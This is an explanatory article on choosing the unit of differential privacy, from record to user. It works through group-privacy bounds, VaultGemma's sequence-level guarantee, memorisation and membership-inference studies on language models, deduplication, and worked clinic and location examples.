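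Real datasets can be much more uneven than the table. Chua and colleagues fine-tuned language models on the Enron emails, messages from employees of the bankrupt energy company. In their training data, the median sender has 2 records and the heaviest has 5,049. An example-level guarantee of (0.5, 10⁻⁸) would convert to ε = 1 for the median sender but give no meaningful guarantee for the heaviest.

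These figures are upper bounds, and whether heavy users are more exposed depends on the mechanism. They are more exposed in the noisy count of asthma messages. Removing Ana's three messages shifts the exact count by 3, so some outputs become e^1.5, or about 4.5, times as likely. For Carla, who wrote one, the largest ratio is e^0.5, or about 1.6. If the hospital instead counts people who wrote about asthma, again with Laplace noise of scale 2, the largest ratio is about 1.6 for anyone who wrote about it, however often. Both counts have the same example-level guarantee, so a reader can't tell from that guarantee alone whether heavy users are more exposed.

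### Tighter rules for Gaussian noise

A mechanism with Gaussian noise satisfies differential privacy for a whole curve of (ε, δ) pairs, with smaller δ at larger ε. Applying the group privacy formula to a single pair ignores the rest of the curve.

*Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) keeps the curve by describing it with a single number, μ. A mechanism is μ-GDP if telling two neighbouring datasets apart from its output is at least as hard as telling a normal distribution with mean 0 from one with mean μ, both with variance 1, on the basis of a single draw. Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to a quantity with sensitivity Δ gives μ = Δ/σ. The exact conversion to (ε, δ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, is

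δ(ε) = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2)

A mechanism that is μ-GDP for one record is kμ-GDP for a group of k records. With Gaussian noise, this is because k records can move the exact answer up to k times as far as one record can, while the noise stays the same. "Gaussian Differential Privacy" proves the result for every μ-GDP mechanism.

A related definition, zero-concentrated differential privacy, requires the Rényi divergence of order α, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, to be at most ρα for every α above 1, where ρ is the privacy parameter. *Concentrated Differential Privacy* (2016) shows that ρ becomes k²ρ for a group of k, and that Gaussian noise reaches this bound exactly. This agrees with the rule for μ, because ρ = μ²/2 for Gaussian noise.

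Suppose the hospital adds Gaussian noise with σ = 10 to its count of messages. One message can change the count by 1, so μ = 0.1, which the hospital could publish as an example-level guarantee of (0.4, 10⁻⁶). A reader who knows only that pair and k = 10 can derive a user-level guarantee of (4, 1.1 × 10⁻⁴), but that δ is far too large for a million users. A reader who also knows that the noise is Gaussian with μ = 0.1 can use μ = 1 for a user, which gives δ = 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ at ε = 4, less than half the generic figure. The same μ also gives a user-level guarantee of (4.9, 10⁻⁶).

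The gain is smaller for a data holder who plans ahead. To reach a user-level guarantee of (8, 10⁻⁶) with k = 10, the hospital could calculate the Gaussian noise for the example-level parameters from the worked example, ε = 0.8 and δ = 4.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, which would require σ of about 7.0. Calculating the noise directly for a user-level sensitivity of 10 gives σ of about 6.5. Training by DP-SGD needs its own calculation, because each step also draws a random sample of the data.

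### Needing fewer users when the data are random

Group privacy must allow for all of a user's records moving the output in the same direction, so extra records per user don't reduce the number of users needed to overcome the noise. Suppose an example-level algorithm needs A/ε records to be accurate despite the noise. To protect users with m records each, group privacy requires running it at ε/m, which takes mA/ε records, or A/ε users. Using only one record from each user would take the same number of users. The algorithm must also be run with a smaller δ.

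If a user's records are independent random draws, their effects partly cancel. Ghazi, Kamath and colleagues (2023) use this in *User-Level Differential Privacy With Few Examples Per User* to convert any example-level algorithm for a statistical task into a user-level one. The conversion reduces the number of users needed for privacy by a factor of roughly √m, where m is the number of records per user.

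Many example-level algorithms need a number of records of the form (log(1/δ)^c/ε) · n_priv + n_stat. Here n_stat is what the task would need without any privacy, n_priv sets the extra cost of privacy, and c is a constant. Apart from constants and further logarithmic factors, the converted algorithm needs this many users:

(1/√m) · (log(1/δ)^(c+3/2)/ε²) · n_priv + n_stat/m + log(1/δ)/ε

The statistical part falls by a factor of m, since it depends only on the total number of records. The privacy part falls by a factor of √m. The last term is the minimum number of users needed, no matter how many records each user has. Earlier researchers had shown that, for estimating how often each item on a fixed list occurs, √m is the best possible saving in the privacy part, up to logarithmic factors.

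The method has two parts. Ghazi and colleagues first prove that, when all records are independent draws from one distribution, an example-level algorithm almost always has nearly the same output distribution whichever user's data is left out. The difference corresponds to an ε that is larger by a factor of about √m, times a logarithmic factor, whereas group privacy would give a factor of m.

Differential privacy has to hold for every dataset, so "almost always" is not enough. The second part therefore tests the dataset. The new algorithm chooses a small random number of users and looks for a group of that size whose removal leaves a dataset on which the outputs are stable in this sense. If no such group exists, it returns a symbol meaning "no answer". Otherwise it picks one of these groups at random, removes that group and then further random users until it has removed a fixed total, and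 runs the original algorithm on the rest. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, that total is 196 users.

The user-level guarantee therefore holds for any data, and only the accuracy depends on the assumption of independent draws. When a user's messages resemble each other more than they resemble other people's, as Ana's three about her asthma do, the theorem no longer guarantees that the test will pass. The theorem also assumes that every user has exactly m records and that ε and δ are below unspecified constants.

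For practical values, the logarithmic factors can outweigh the saving. A simpler version of the theorem compares the two numbers of users at the same ε, with a factor of log(1/δ)^1.5/(ε√m). At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the numerator is about 51, so even if every hidden constant were 1, each user would need more than 2,600 records before this bound improved on keeping one record per user. The true requirement may be lower, since these are upper bounds. Ghazi and colleagues think it plausible that one factor of 1/ε in the main result is unnecessary.

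An earlier conversion, in *Stability is Stable* (2023), suits the opposite situation, where there are very few users and each has a great many records. Each user runs the same example-level algorithm on their own data with shared random numbers, and a private selection step picks an answer that many of them reached. If the original algorithm needs n records, each user must have on the order of n², which is about a million records when n is 1,000.

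The conversion by Ghazi and colleagues is also slow. Its stability test compares the output distributions that result from leaving out different groups of users, so the running time grows at least in proportion to the number of possible outputs. That may be acceptable for a table with a few possible answers, but it is infeasible for a language model, whose possible outputs are all the settings of its weights. Ghazi and colleagues consider it unlikely that any efficient method could work for every task with as few users, and they note that even an algorithm designed for convex optimisation can take more than polynomial time in the worst case.

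## Why repeated content escapes example-level protection

An example-level guarantee limits the influence of each record separately. If a fact appears in fifty records, those records together can clearly affect the output even when no single record does.

Suppose the hospital trains a language model on its advice messages with DP-SGD, and Ana signs every message with her phone number. At each step, the training software draws some messages and computes a gradient for each, which is the change to the model's weights that would make it predict that message better. The software shortens any gradient longer than a fixed length C to length C, adds the gradients up, and adds Gaussian noise in proportion to C. One message can move the sum by at most C. Fifty messages that end in the same digits have gradients that point partly in the same direction, and in the worst case they move the sum by 50C.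 The noise stays the same, because the software treats the fifty messages as unrelated.

We can simplify the calculation by treating all of training as one noisy sum, with noise of standard deviation 10C. An observer who tests for the number and accepts false alarms in 5% of runs can detect one copy in at most 6% of runs. The maximum rises to 26% with ten copies and 99.96% with fifty.

User-level training adds up Ana's gradients before shortening the result to C, so all her messages share one allowance. The observer's chance of detecting the number stays at 6% or less no matter how often she repeats it. This limit holds only if all the copies are hers, because a relative who writes the same number has a separate allowance.

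### The customer who bought 610 coffees

*Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023) illustrates the problem with a count. NIST replaced this draft with a final version in March 2025. A shop wants to publish how many pumpkin spice lattes it sold in October, and its database has one row per sale. It sold 632, 610 of them to one customer, X. An adversary knows everyone else's purchases, which total 22 lattes, and wants to find out whether X bought fewer than 30 or more than 200.

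Event-level privacy gives little protection here, because the adversary's two possibilities are at least 172 sales apart. At ε = 1, the published count is almost always close enough to 632 for the adversary to subtract 22 and conclude that X bought about 610. Event-level privacy does make it hard to tell whether X bought 610 lattes or 611. (The draft gives this pair as 632 and 633, but 632 is the shop's total.)

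Near and Darais then switch to a user-level definition, in which X's purchases can change from any number to any other in one step. The guarantee now covers the adversary's question, but the count becomes much less accurate. If the shop allows for 610 lattes per customer, Laplace noise at ε = 1 gives a margin of error of about 1,830 on a total of 632. If it counts at most 10 lattes per customer, the margin falls to 30, but the capped total can't exceed 32. An accurate total would reveal X's purchases, because they make up nearly all of it.

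Repeated content can reveal a pattern even when no two rows in a dataset match. Near and Darais also consider taxi records, where event-level privacy protects a single trip but not the home or workplace that a passenger travels to every day. Event-level privacy for a smart electricity meter protects one reading but not the steady consumption of someone who runs Bitcoin mining equipment.

### VaultGemma's sequences

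Language-model training has the same problem on a far larger scale. *VaultGemma* (2025), a technical report from Google, describes a one-billion-parameter model trained from scratch with differential privacy, the largest open model of its kind at the time. Google used the same data mixture as for its Gemma 2 models, about 13 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and divided it into sequences of 1,024 tokens. The guarantee covers one sequence, with ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ under zero-out adjacency.

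The mixture draws on many sources, and Google deliberately repeated some documents to give certain sources more weight. A single document could appear up to seven times, though documents from most sources appeared fewer than three times. Under the guarantee, repeated sequences are separate units of privacy.

Repeated content differs from repeated passes over the data. Training took 100,000 steps with about 518,000 sequences each, or 52 billion draws in total. Since 13 trillion tokens make roughly 13 billion sequences, the software drew each one about four times on average. The ε of 2 covers all those draws, because privacy accounting adds up the privacy loss from every step. A second copy of a sequence in the mixture has its own draws and its own ε of 2.

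If a document fills one sequence and enters the mixture seven times, the group privacy formula gives ε = 7 × 2 = 14 and multiplies δ by (e^14 − 1)/(e^2 − 1), about 188,000. The document's guarantee is therefore about (14, 2.1 × 10⁻⁵). An observer who starts out 50% sure that a sequence was in the training data can become at most 88% sure if it appears once. For this document the limit is 99.9999%, which is effectively no limit. A document that enters twice has a guarantee of (4, 9.2 × 10⁻¹⁰) and a limit of 98%.

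These figures are upper bounds, not measured leaks, and a direct calculation from the noise and sampling rate would probably give a smaller ε. The bound is weaker for longer documents. The formula's δ is already above 1 at 13 sequences, so it gives no guarantee for a document that fills two sequences and appears seven times, for a total of 14.

In *VaultGemma*, Google's post announcing the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) write that if a fact occurs in only one training sequence, "VaultGemma essentially does not know that fact", but if many sequences contain information about it, the model can generally provide it. They consider sequences a natural privacy unit for this training mixture, but recommend user-level privacy where the data map clearly to users.

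"Essentially does not know" slightly overstates the protection at ε = 2, which allows an answer to become up to 7.4 times as likely. The rest of the statement describes how any useful model has to work. VaultGemma can name a country's capital because thousands of pages mention it, and DP-SGD would treat a phone number that appeared just as often the same way.

### Testing for memorised text

Google also tested whether VaultGemma reproduces its training data. The researchers took about a million samples spread evenly across the sources, gave the model 50 tokens from each, and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They counted a continuation as exact if every token matched and as approximate if it came within 10% of the original. They detected no memorisation of either kind, whereas every Gemma model without differential privacy showed some.

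Diwan, Wang and Alabi (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, object that a uniform sample consists mostly of text that appears once, which language models almost never reproduce. They instead tested 14,460 passages of 100 tokens from a benchmark based on the Pile, a large public collection of text. Each passage appears in the Pile at least five times. Its first 50 tokens, which serve as the prompt, have only one continuation in the Pile, and that continuation doesn't simply repeat the prompt or itself.

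| Model | Exact, one attempt | Within 10%, one attempt | Exact, best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 7.6% | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7% | 18.2% | not reported |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.9% | 17.1% | 13.6% |
| Gemma 7B | 13.6% | 21.2% | not reported |

VaultGemma exactly completed about 30% fewer passages than Gemma 2 2B, which Google trained on the same kind of data mixture without differential privacy. Allowing five attempts instead of one raised both models' rates by roughly a quarter, so the private model gave no additional protection against repeated attempts.

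The two tests don't conflict, because they sampled different text, and neither contradicts the guarantee. Suppose that all 14,460 passages were impossible to guess and that each appeared in seven training sequences. The chance that VaultGemma completed a given passage would then be at most about 2.1 × 10⁻⁵, and the expected number of exact completions in the whole test would be less than one. Diwan and colleagues found about 1,100, or 7.6%. If the guarantee holds, almost all the completed passages were either at least partly predictable or present in more than seven sequences. For passages that nobody could guess, the formula allows a 7.6% completion rate only when they appear in 12 or more sequences.

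The main weakness of the experiment is that some of the 7.6% may be ordinary prediction. Diwan and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Ken Ziyu Liu and others on language models that complete passages word for word without having trained on them. They could not check what VaultGemma had trained on, and a passage's frequency in the Pile is only a rough guide to its frequency in Google's mixture. A control set of passages that VaultGemma could not have seen would have shown how much was prediction.

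One example is hard to explain that way. VaultGemma correctly completed a SHA-1 hash, a 40-character code that looks random, when given the first half. The odds of guessing the other 20 characters are about one in 10²⁴, so the code must have appeared in the training data, and by the calculation above probably in more than seven sequences.

Differences in size and ability also complicate the comparison with other models. Gemma 2 2B has twice as many parameters as VaultGemma, and larger models tend to memorise more. VaultGemma is also weaker in general. It scores 52% on a set of easy science questions, compared with 71% for Gemma 3 1B, and Google compares VaultGemma's overall ability to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. A weaker model completes less text of every kind, including text it has never seen, so the 30% gap does not cleanly measure how much memorisation differential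 privacy prevented.

Diwan and colleagues also sent VaultGemma 200 short prompts asking for the contact details of people with common first names. In two cases the answer matched a real person whose details they found on the web. They say this is not calibrated evidence of memorisation.

### Fifty copies without a leak

A weak guarantee does not mean that information leaks. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in a fine-tuning dataset, each repeated between 1 and 50 times. They fine-tuned four models of one or two billion parameters, including VaultGemma, on these records and 75,000 others. Their attacker could query the fine-tuned model and knew the text before each secret, but not the secret.

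Without protection, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B leaked at least half of the secrets that appeared 10 times. Gemma 3 1B reached that level at 50 copies, and VaultGemma never did. Clipping gradients without adding noise raised the threshold to 50 copies for Llama and 20 for Gemma 2, and left Gemma 3 at 50. With full DP-SGD at an example-level guarantee of (5, 10⁻⁵), the attacker recovered nothing from any of the four models, even at 50 copies.

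The group privacy formula gives no guarantee in this experiment at four or more copies, so the result shows how far the bound can be from what an attacker achieves. It also shows that the noise provided much of the protection, since clipping alone did not prevent extraction.

I don't think the zero result shows that such secrets are safe in general. Only 80 of the secrets appeared 50 times, and a true extraction rate of nearly 4% could still produce none out of 80. The attacker also had to make the model write out a complete address or number, which is much harder than detecting that the model had trained on it.

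### Inferring that a person took part

That detection alone can reveal private information. If a hospital fine-tunes a model only on messages from patients with a rare disease, anyone who learns that Ana's messages were among them learns her diagnosis. *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues, 2023) shows how an attacker can detect that a person's messages were used without having any of the training messages. The attacker needs a few other texts by that person and a way to query the probability the model assigns to a given text.

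For t texts x₁, …, x_t by the same person, the attacker computes

score = (1/t) · Σ log( p(x_i) / p_ref(x_i) )

Here p is the probability under the fine-tuned model and p_ref is that under a reference model that never trained on Ana's data, such as the same model before fine-tuning. A high score means fine-tuning made Ana's way of writing more probable, which suggests her messages were used in it.

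Averaging makes the attack powerful. If fine-tuning on Ana's messages shifts the value for each of her texts by 0.2 standard deviations, an attacker learns almost nothing from one text. But the average over 100 independent texts shifts by 2 of its own standard deviations, which is easy to notice.

Kandpal and colleagues tested the attack on models of 125 million and 1.3 billion parameters, which they fine-tuned on Reddit comments, news articles grouped by website, and the Enron emails. They held out a tenth of each user's texts for the attacker. On some datasets the attack separated participants from non-participants almost perfectly. It worked particularly well on the Enron emails, which had only 136 senders, with a median of 279 emails each.

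They also derived a bound that explains which users are at risk. If the models match their data distributions perfectly, a user's expected score is at most α · χ², where α is the user's share of the fine-tuning data and χ² measures how much their writing differs from everybody else's. A user with a small share and an ordinary style has a score near zero. Heavy contributors and people with unusual habits are easier to detect, and even a fixed signature or favourite phrase makes a difference. When the researchers planted such features in artificial users, the attack's success, measured by the area under the ROC curve, rose by up to 40%.

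Example-level differential privacy made the attack less successful but did not prevent it. Capping the number of texts per user also helped, but is practical only when a dataset has many users. Kandpal and colleagues concluded that the field needed user-level methods that work at the scale of language models.

Those experiments are now three years old, and more recent attacks have focused on single texts. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) trained over 4,000 reference models to show that strong attacks can succeed against pre-trained models as well as fine-tuned ones. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, need only one reference model, the one from before fine-tuning. Where the fine-tuned model predicts the wrong token, they check whether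 it still gives the right token more probability than the reference model does. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, their attack detects 14.0% of training texts, compared with 1.8% for earlier methods.

An example-level guarantee of ε = 2 would cap that detection rate at about 0.74%, so example-level privacy is a good defence against an attacker who asks about one text that appears once. But an attacker who asks about a person can combine evidence from several texts. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) pools evidence from separate chunks of a document to decide whether a model trained on the whole document. Better signals from each text should make attacks on people stronger too, although none of these three papers tests that.

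### Removing the copies

Since repetition causes much of the trouble, deleting duplicates before training is an obvious remedy, and it works well for exact copies. *Randomized Masked Finetuning* (2025) reports that Nikhil Kandpal, Eric Wallace and Colin Raffel found in 2022 that models reproduce a passage more often the more copies they train on. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language-model theory, reports that they then retrained models on deduplicated data, which significantly reduced the privacy risk.

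Exact deduplication also strengthens the formal guarantee. Suppose the software keeps one copy of every distinct record and then trains with example-level (ε, δ)-differential privacy. Deleting one of a record's fifty copies from the original data leaves the deduplicated data unchanged, and deleting all fifty removes only one record from it, so the same (ε, δ) guarantee covers all fifty copies together.

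Deduplication extends example-level protection to repeated content only if it works on the same units that the guarantee protects. If the guarantee protects sequences but the software removes duplicate documents before packing the rest, a paragraph quoted in two documents can still end up in two sequences. Sampling some documents several times, as Google did for VaultGemma, also puts copies back in.

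Most repeated facts aren't exact copies. Ana may give her phone number in fifty messages that are otherwise different. Approximate copies can cause memorisation too, as *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) notes. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) found this in a model that was fine-tuned in repeated rounds. Later rounds led the model to memorise 177 email addresses that had no exact duplicates in the training data. When the researchers removed the texts that overlapped with those addresses, for instance through a matching name, and repeated the rounds, the model memorised only 10 of them.

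Near-copies also distort a common measure of memorisation, which compares how well a model predicts an example when trained with and without it. If a near-copy remains in the data, the model predicts the example well either way, so the example appears not to have been memorised. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) warns that the measure can fall short for this reason. Example-level privacy has the same limitation, because it also compares datasets that differ in one example, and any near-copies remain in both.

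Other evidence suggests some leakage survives deduplication. In *Leak It*, Maricato (2026) drew many samples from language models and recovered a small number of training documents word for word. Maricato detected no reduction when the model had trained on a deduplicated corpus. Kandpal and colleagues found that user inference attacks are easier when one person's data contains duplicates, but also work without them, since a person's style and subjects recur even when the sentences don't.

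A data holder could also remove near-copies, but this can weaken the guarantee. Suppose a program reads the messages in order and drops any message that resembles one it has already kept. Message A comes first, then B, which resembles A, and then twenty messages that resemble B but neither A nor each other. The program keeps A, drops B and keeps the other twenty. Without A, it would have kept B and dropped all twenty. Deleting one message from the original data therefore changes the filtered data by 22 records, so an example-level guarantee on the filtered data protects A only through the group privacy formula for 22 records. A filter that judges each message on its own, for example by checking it against a fixed public list, avoids this problem but misses copies that aren't on the list.

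## Choosing the unit of privacy for a dataset

Few data holders can remove every repeated fact from a dataset, so the unit of privacy has to account for repetition. The safest procedure is to start with user-level privacy and choose a weaker unit only when measurements justify it. Near and Darais, who consider the unit in many ways more important than ε, recommend the first three steps of this procedure.

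1. Take the user as the candidate unit.
2. Write each feared harm as two situations that an observer might want to tell apart.
3. Work out the dataset for each situation, and check whether the two datasets are neighbours under the candidate unit.
4. Count the users, and find out how many records each one may have.
5. Estimate the noise, and compare it with the error that the results can tolerate.
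6. If the noise is too large, try a different question or a lower contribution bound. Only then consider a weaker unit, and repeat steps 2 and 3 for it.

### A clinic with 10,000 patients

Suppose a clinic with 10,000 patients wants to publish how many notes its doctors wrote last year. Its records system accepts at most 12 notes per patient per year, and the true total is 45,000. The clinic uses add/remove adjacency, and a single user-level change may add or remove some or all of one patient's notes.

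The table lists four pairs of situations that the clinic doesn't want an outsider to tell apart. For each pair, it gives the number of steps between the two datasets under three candidate units. Ana's 12 notes come from 12 different days.

| Two situations | Note | Patient per day | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana has 12 notes, or was never a patient | 12 | 12 | 1 |
| Ana's visit on 3 March left two notes, or she did not come that day | 2 | 1 | 1 |
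| One note about a miscarriage exists, or it does not | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All 12 of Ana's notes are psychiatric, or all 12 are about her skin | 24 | 24 | 2 |

Datasets one step apart are neighbours, and the guarantee applies to them directly. For datasets further apart, the group privacy formula multiplies ε by the number of steps. With ε = 1 and the note as the unit, the first pair has a bound of 12, and an observer who starts 50% sure that Ana was a patient could become 99.9994% sure. The last pair is two steps apart even at the user level, because one step removes her psychiatric notes and another adds the other notes. If neighbours were defined by replacing one user's data, the pair would be one step apart.

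The check can also show that the user is too small a unit. If the clinic wants to hide that Ana and her brother share an inherited disease, the two datasets differ in two patients, and the bound on ε doubles.

The clinic needs only the limit of 12 to set the noise level. It can use that number without using any of ε because the limit is a rule of the records system, not a fact about last year's patients. A data holder without such a rule can fix a limit in advance, or use part of ε to estimate a high percentile of records per user with a user-level mechanism.

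| Unit | Most that one unit can change the count | 95% margin of error at ε = 1 | Resulting ε for a patient with 12 notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note | 1 | 3 | 12 |
| Patient per day, at most two notes a day | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Patient | 12 | 36 | 1 |

The last column is calculated from the Laplace noise, whose scale is the second column divided by ε. Protecting whole patients makes the noise 12 times as large, but 36 notes are only 0.08% of 45,000, so the clinic has no reason to consider a weaker unit for this count.

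For user-level privacy, the number of users matters more than the number of records. If the same 45,000 notes came from 50 patients, with a limit of 900 notes per patient, the user-level margin would be about 2,700 notes, or 6% of the total.

Narrower questions are harder to answer accurately because their counts are smaller. If the clinic can tolerate an error of 5%, a user-level margin of 36 is acceptable for counts of at least 720, and a note-level margin of 3 is acceptable for counts of at least 60. Suppose 40 notes mention a rare blood disease. A margin of 36 makes that count useless, but the clinic can count the patients with at least one such note. One patient changes this count by at most 1, so the margin is 3 with full user-level protection. If there are nine such patients, the published number will usually be between 6 and 12, which may be good enough to plan staffing. The clinic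 could also combine several years of data if it raises the limit per patient to match.

A lower contribution bound helps small counts more than large ones. Keeping at most four notes per patient cuts the margin from 36 to 12, but suppose it also discards 6,000 of the 45,000 notes. The total would then be too low by 6,000, which far outweighs the reduction in noise. If the count of 40 notes on the blood disease lost the same share, it would drop by only about five, while its margin would shrink by 24.

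A table that lists only the diagnoses that occur can also reveal a patient with a unique one. Amin and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a list of popular recipe searches, where publishing a count for the misspelling "kasagna" would reveal that somebody typed it. Their system, Plume, counts the distinct users in each category, adds noise, and tends to publish only categories with enough users. For user-level privacy, the clinic must likewise count patients rather than notes, since one person with 12 notes could otherwise be enough to put a rare diagnosis over the threshold.

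### When a single record is enough

Example-level privacy is appropriate when the system allows each person only one record, as in a register with one row per birth.

Example-level privacy can also be enough when the harm lies in a single event. A customer may not mind others knowing that she shops at a pharmacy, but may mind very much if they learn that she bought a pregnancy test on a certain day. *PrivSTD* (Ye, Hu et al., 2026), a paper on publishing maps of where people are at different times, associates event-level privacy with sparse or occasional events such as call records and health reports. The condition fails if the event recurs, as a monthly prescription does.

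The data holder should also check that each event occupies one row. NIST's glossary entry for *event-level privacy* gives a single transaction and a single row as examples of the unit. If the clinic's software stores every correction to a note as a new row, a note with five corrections fills six rows, and row-level privacy at ε = 1 guarantees only ε = 6 for the whole note.

Some data, such as VaultGemma's training text, have no reliable link to people, so one record or one sequence may be the only practical unit. Records without names can often still be linked, because an account number, device identifier or pseudonym is enough to group them and cap each group's contribution. Amin and colleagues point out that Plume can protect any unit for which the data holder can supply an identifier.

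### When it is not

The sensitive fact in a medical history is often a condition that appears in most of the patient's notes. A patient on dialysis has notes about it all year, so hiding any one of them does not hide the dialysis. Messages have the same problem, since a signature, a writing style or a quarrel with an employer can appear in dozens of them.

Location data repeat even more. A phone that reports its position every ten minutes sends 48 reports during eight hours at home, and 1,440 over 30 nights. With event-level privacy at ε = 0.01, which looks very strict, the bound for all 1,440 reports together is 14.4. An observer may be unable to tell whether Ana was at home at 2:10 on one night but still find out where she lives.

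Ye and colleagues note that most methods for publishing maps of people's locations use event-level privacy, because protecting a person's whole trajectory requires much more noise. A phone that reports its location every 10 minutes sends 4,320 reports in 30 days. If the map counts all of them, user-level privacy at ε = 1 gives each cell a margin of error of about 13,000. The noise is a bigger problem on a finer map. Going from a 3 by 3 grid to a 32 by 32 grid divides the average count per cell by more than 100, while the noise in each cell stays the same. Before settling for event-level privacy, the publisher could keep one random report per person per day, which lowers the contribution bound to 30 and the margin to 90.

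In chat logs, a person who asks an assistant about debt may write forty messages in one conversation and return the following week. A single message is therefore too small a unit. Using the conversation as the unit protects any one visit, but not the fact that they keep coming back.

*Click Without Compromise* explains why advertising records need user-level protection too, even though they look like isolated events. Suppose a campaign for a diabetes drug runs on several websites. The paper argues that hiding whether a person ever engaged with the campaign matters more than hiding one click on one Instagram advertisement.

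### Units between a record and a person

The most common compromise is one user's data for one day. It protects everything Ana did on 3 March, no matter how many records she generated, but not what she does every day. Her commute appears on about 250 days a year, so removing it takes 250 steps in the group privacy formula. An overnight hospital stay spans two days, so removing it takes two. *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* describes the same idea with a month as the unit. Ana could then deny any account of what she did in March, but an observer might still become confident about her long-term habits. Near and Darais warn that privacy limits that reset periodically can be much weaker than a limit on the total.

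A dataset can limit each user's daily contributions and still use the user, rather than the user-day, as its unit of privacy. *Click Without Compromise* limits what each user can contribute per day but adds up the privacy loss over the whole campaign, which gives a user-level guarantee. Suppose an advertiser publishes a count every day for 30 days, each person can change each day's count by at most 2, and each count has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 20. For one user's data on one day, μ is 2/20 = 0.1, which gives a guarantee of (0.4, 10⁻⁶). For a user who contributes every day, the same noise gives a μ that is √30 times larger, or 0.55, and a guarantee of (2.5, 10⁻⁶). Publishing only the first guarantee would make the release look much safer than it is for regular customers.

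Software on a phone can often identify the device but not its owner, so one device is a natural unit for it. However, the device-level ε applies to a person only if they use one device. Somebody with a phone, a tablet and a work laptop has three units, so a device-level ε of 1 gives that person a bound of 3. Replacing a phone also adds a unit. When a family shares a tablet, hiding the device hides everyone who uses it.

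For some kinds of language-model training, the natural unit is one prompt. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung, 2026) studies a method in which a model writes several answers to a prompt, a program scores them, and training makes the correct ones more likely. The prompts may be confidential, such as problems from an exam that the examiners want to reuse. To protect them, the method combines the gradients of all the answers to one prompt and clips the result once. Limiting the influence of each answer separately would not protect the prompt, because all the answers depend on it and their scores depend on each other.

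At ε = 8, Zhao and colleagues' private model scored 2.65 percentage points higher on MATH, a set of competition problems, than a control trained the same way but without the marks. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, it scored 3.24 points higher. The guarantee covers one problem with its reference answer. A teacher who contributed three problems has a bound of ε = 24 by group privacy, and Zhao and colleagues say that protecting people requires either that formula or separate accounting for each person.

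The smallest unit in recent work is one character. *Protecting User Prompts via Character-Level Differential Privacy* (Batan Arachchige, Asghar and colleagues, 2026) describes software meant to hide personal details from the company that runs a chatbot. Before a prompt leaves the user's computer, the software keeps each character with probability e^ε/(93 + e^ε) and otherwise replaces it with one of the 93 other printable characters. The chatbot can often reconstruct a common word from the context, but the context gives little help with a name or a phone number.

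The ε for a word is the ε per character times the word's length. At ε = 5 per character, a ten-digit phone number has a bound of 50, which is too large to be a useful guarantee. Each digit has only a 61% chance of surviving, so the whole number survives less than 1% of the time. But this protects the number only if the attacker can't guess the missing digits, an assumption that isn't part of the differential privacy guarantee.

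In tests on hospital records and the Enron emails, two language models from 2024, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o mini, restored tagged identifiers at close to the rate expected for random strings, and other words much more often. A stronger model might recover more from the surrounding text. The method also exposes a good deal by design. It leaves spaces in place, so the provider sees the length of every word. If Ana writes that she has asthma, the model may well restore "asthma" because it is a common word. Her name is better hidden, but that protects her little if the provider already knows whose account it is.

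### Enforcing two budgets at once

A data holder may want a strict limit for each record and a separate limit for each person. For a single noisy count, it can meet both by using the larger of the two noise scales they require. If the clinic wants ε = 1 per patient and ε = 0.2 per note, the patient limit requires Laplace noise of scale 12 and the note limit requires scale 5, so it uses 12. Each note then gets ε = 1/12, which is below the 0.2 limit. The note limit affects the noise only if it is stricter than 1/12. At 0.05 per note, the noise needs a scale of 20, and a patient's ε falls to 0.6.

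Choosing a unit is harder when budgets vary across records and across people. Ding and colleagues give the example of a bank, where a large cash deposit needs more protection than a coffee purchase and some customers need more confidentiality because of their occupations. When several banks pool their data, no single bank can set a total budget for a customer that protects the customer's records at all the other banks. A customer may have a total budget of 2 and a single record with a budget of 0.1, and enforcing the total does not enforce the record's smaller budget.

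One solution is to give every record the strictest budget that could apply. Suppose ordinary notes have a budget of 0.5, psychiatric notes have 0.1, and each patient has a total of 1 to divide among up to 12 notes. Every record then gets a budget of 1/12, which is stricter than 0.1, and every count needs noise of scale 12 even if no patient has more than three notes.

Ding and colleagues' framework instead chooses a threshold τ. It discards records whose budget is below τ, treats the rest as having a budget of exactly τ, and keeps only as many records per person as fit into that person's total budget. In the clinic, τ = 0.1 keeps both kinds of notes, up to ten per patient. Setting τ = 0.5 discards all the psychiatric notes and keeps two notes per patient, but the noise is about five times smaller. Any mechanism with a record-level guarantee can then run on the remaining data, with some allowance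 for the side effects of capping. The framework picks τ with another private mechanism, because the best value depends on the data.

This method reduced the error on counts, sums and maximums by a factor of 16.6 on average compared with the best alternative in each setting. The median was 6.6, so a few very large gains pull up the average. It assumes that the rules assigning the budgets are public and that each record belongs to one person.

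### How firmly to hold to the user level

Near and Darais call user-level privacy the "safest default". Amin and colleagues go further and say that a guarantee that hides single records but may expose the people who contribute many is "often unacceptable" in the real world. They add in a footnote that the right unit depends on the application, but their only example of another unit is a larger one, a group of users.

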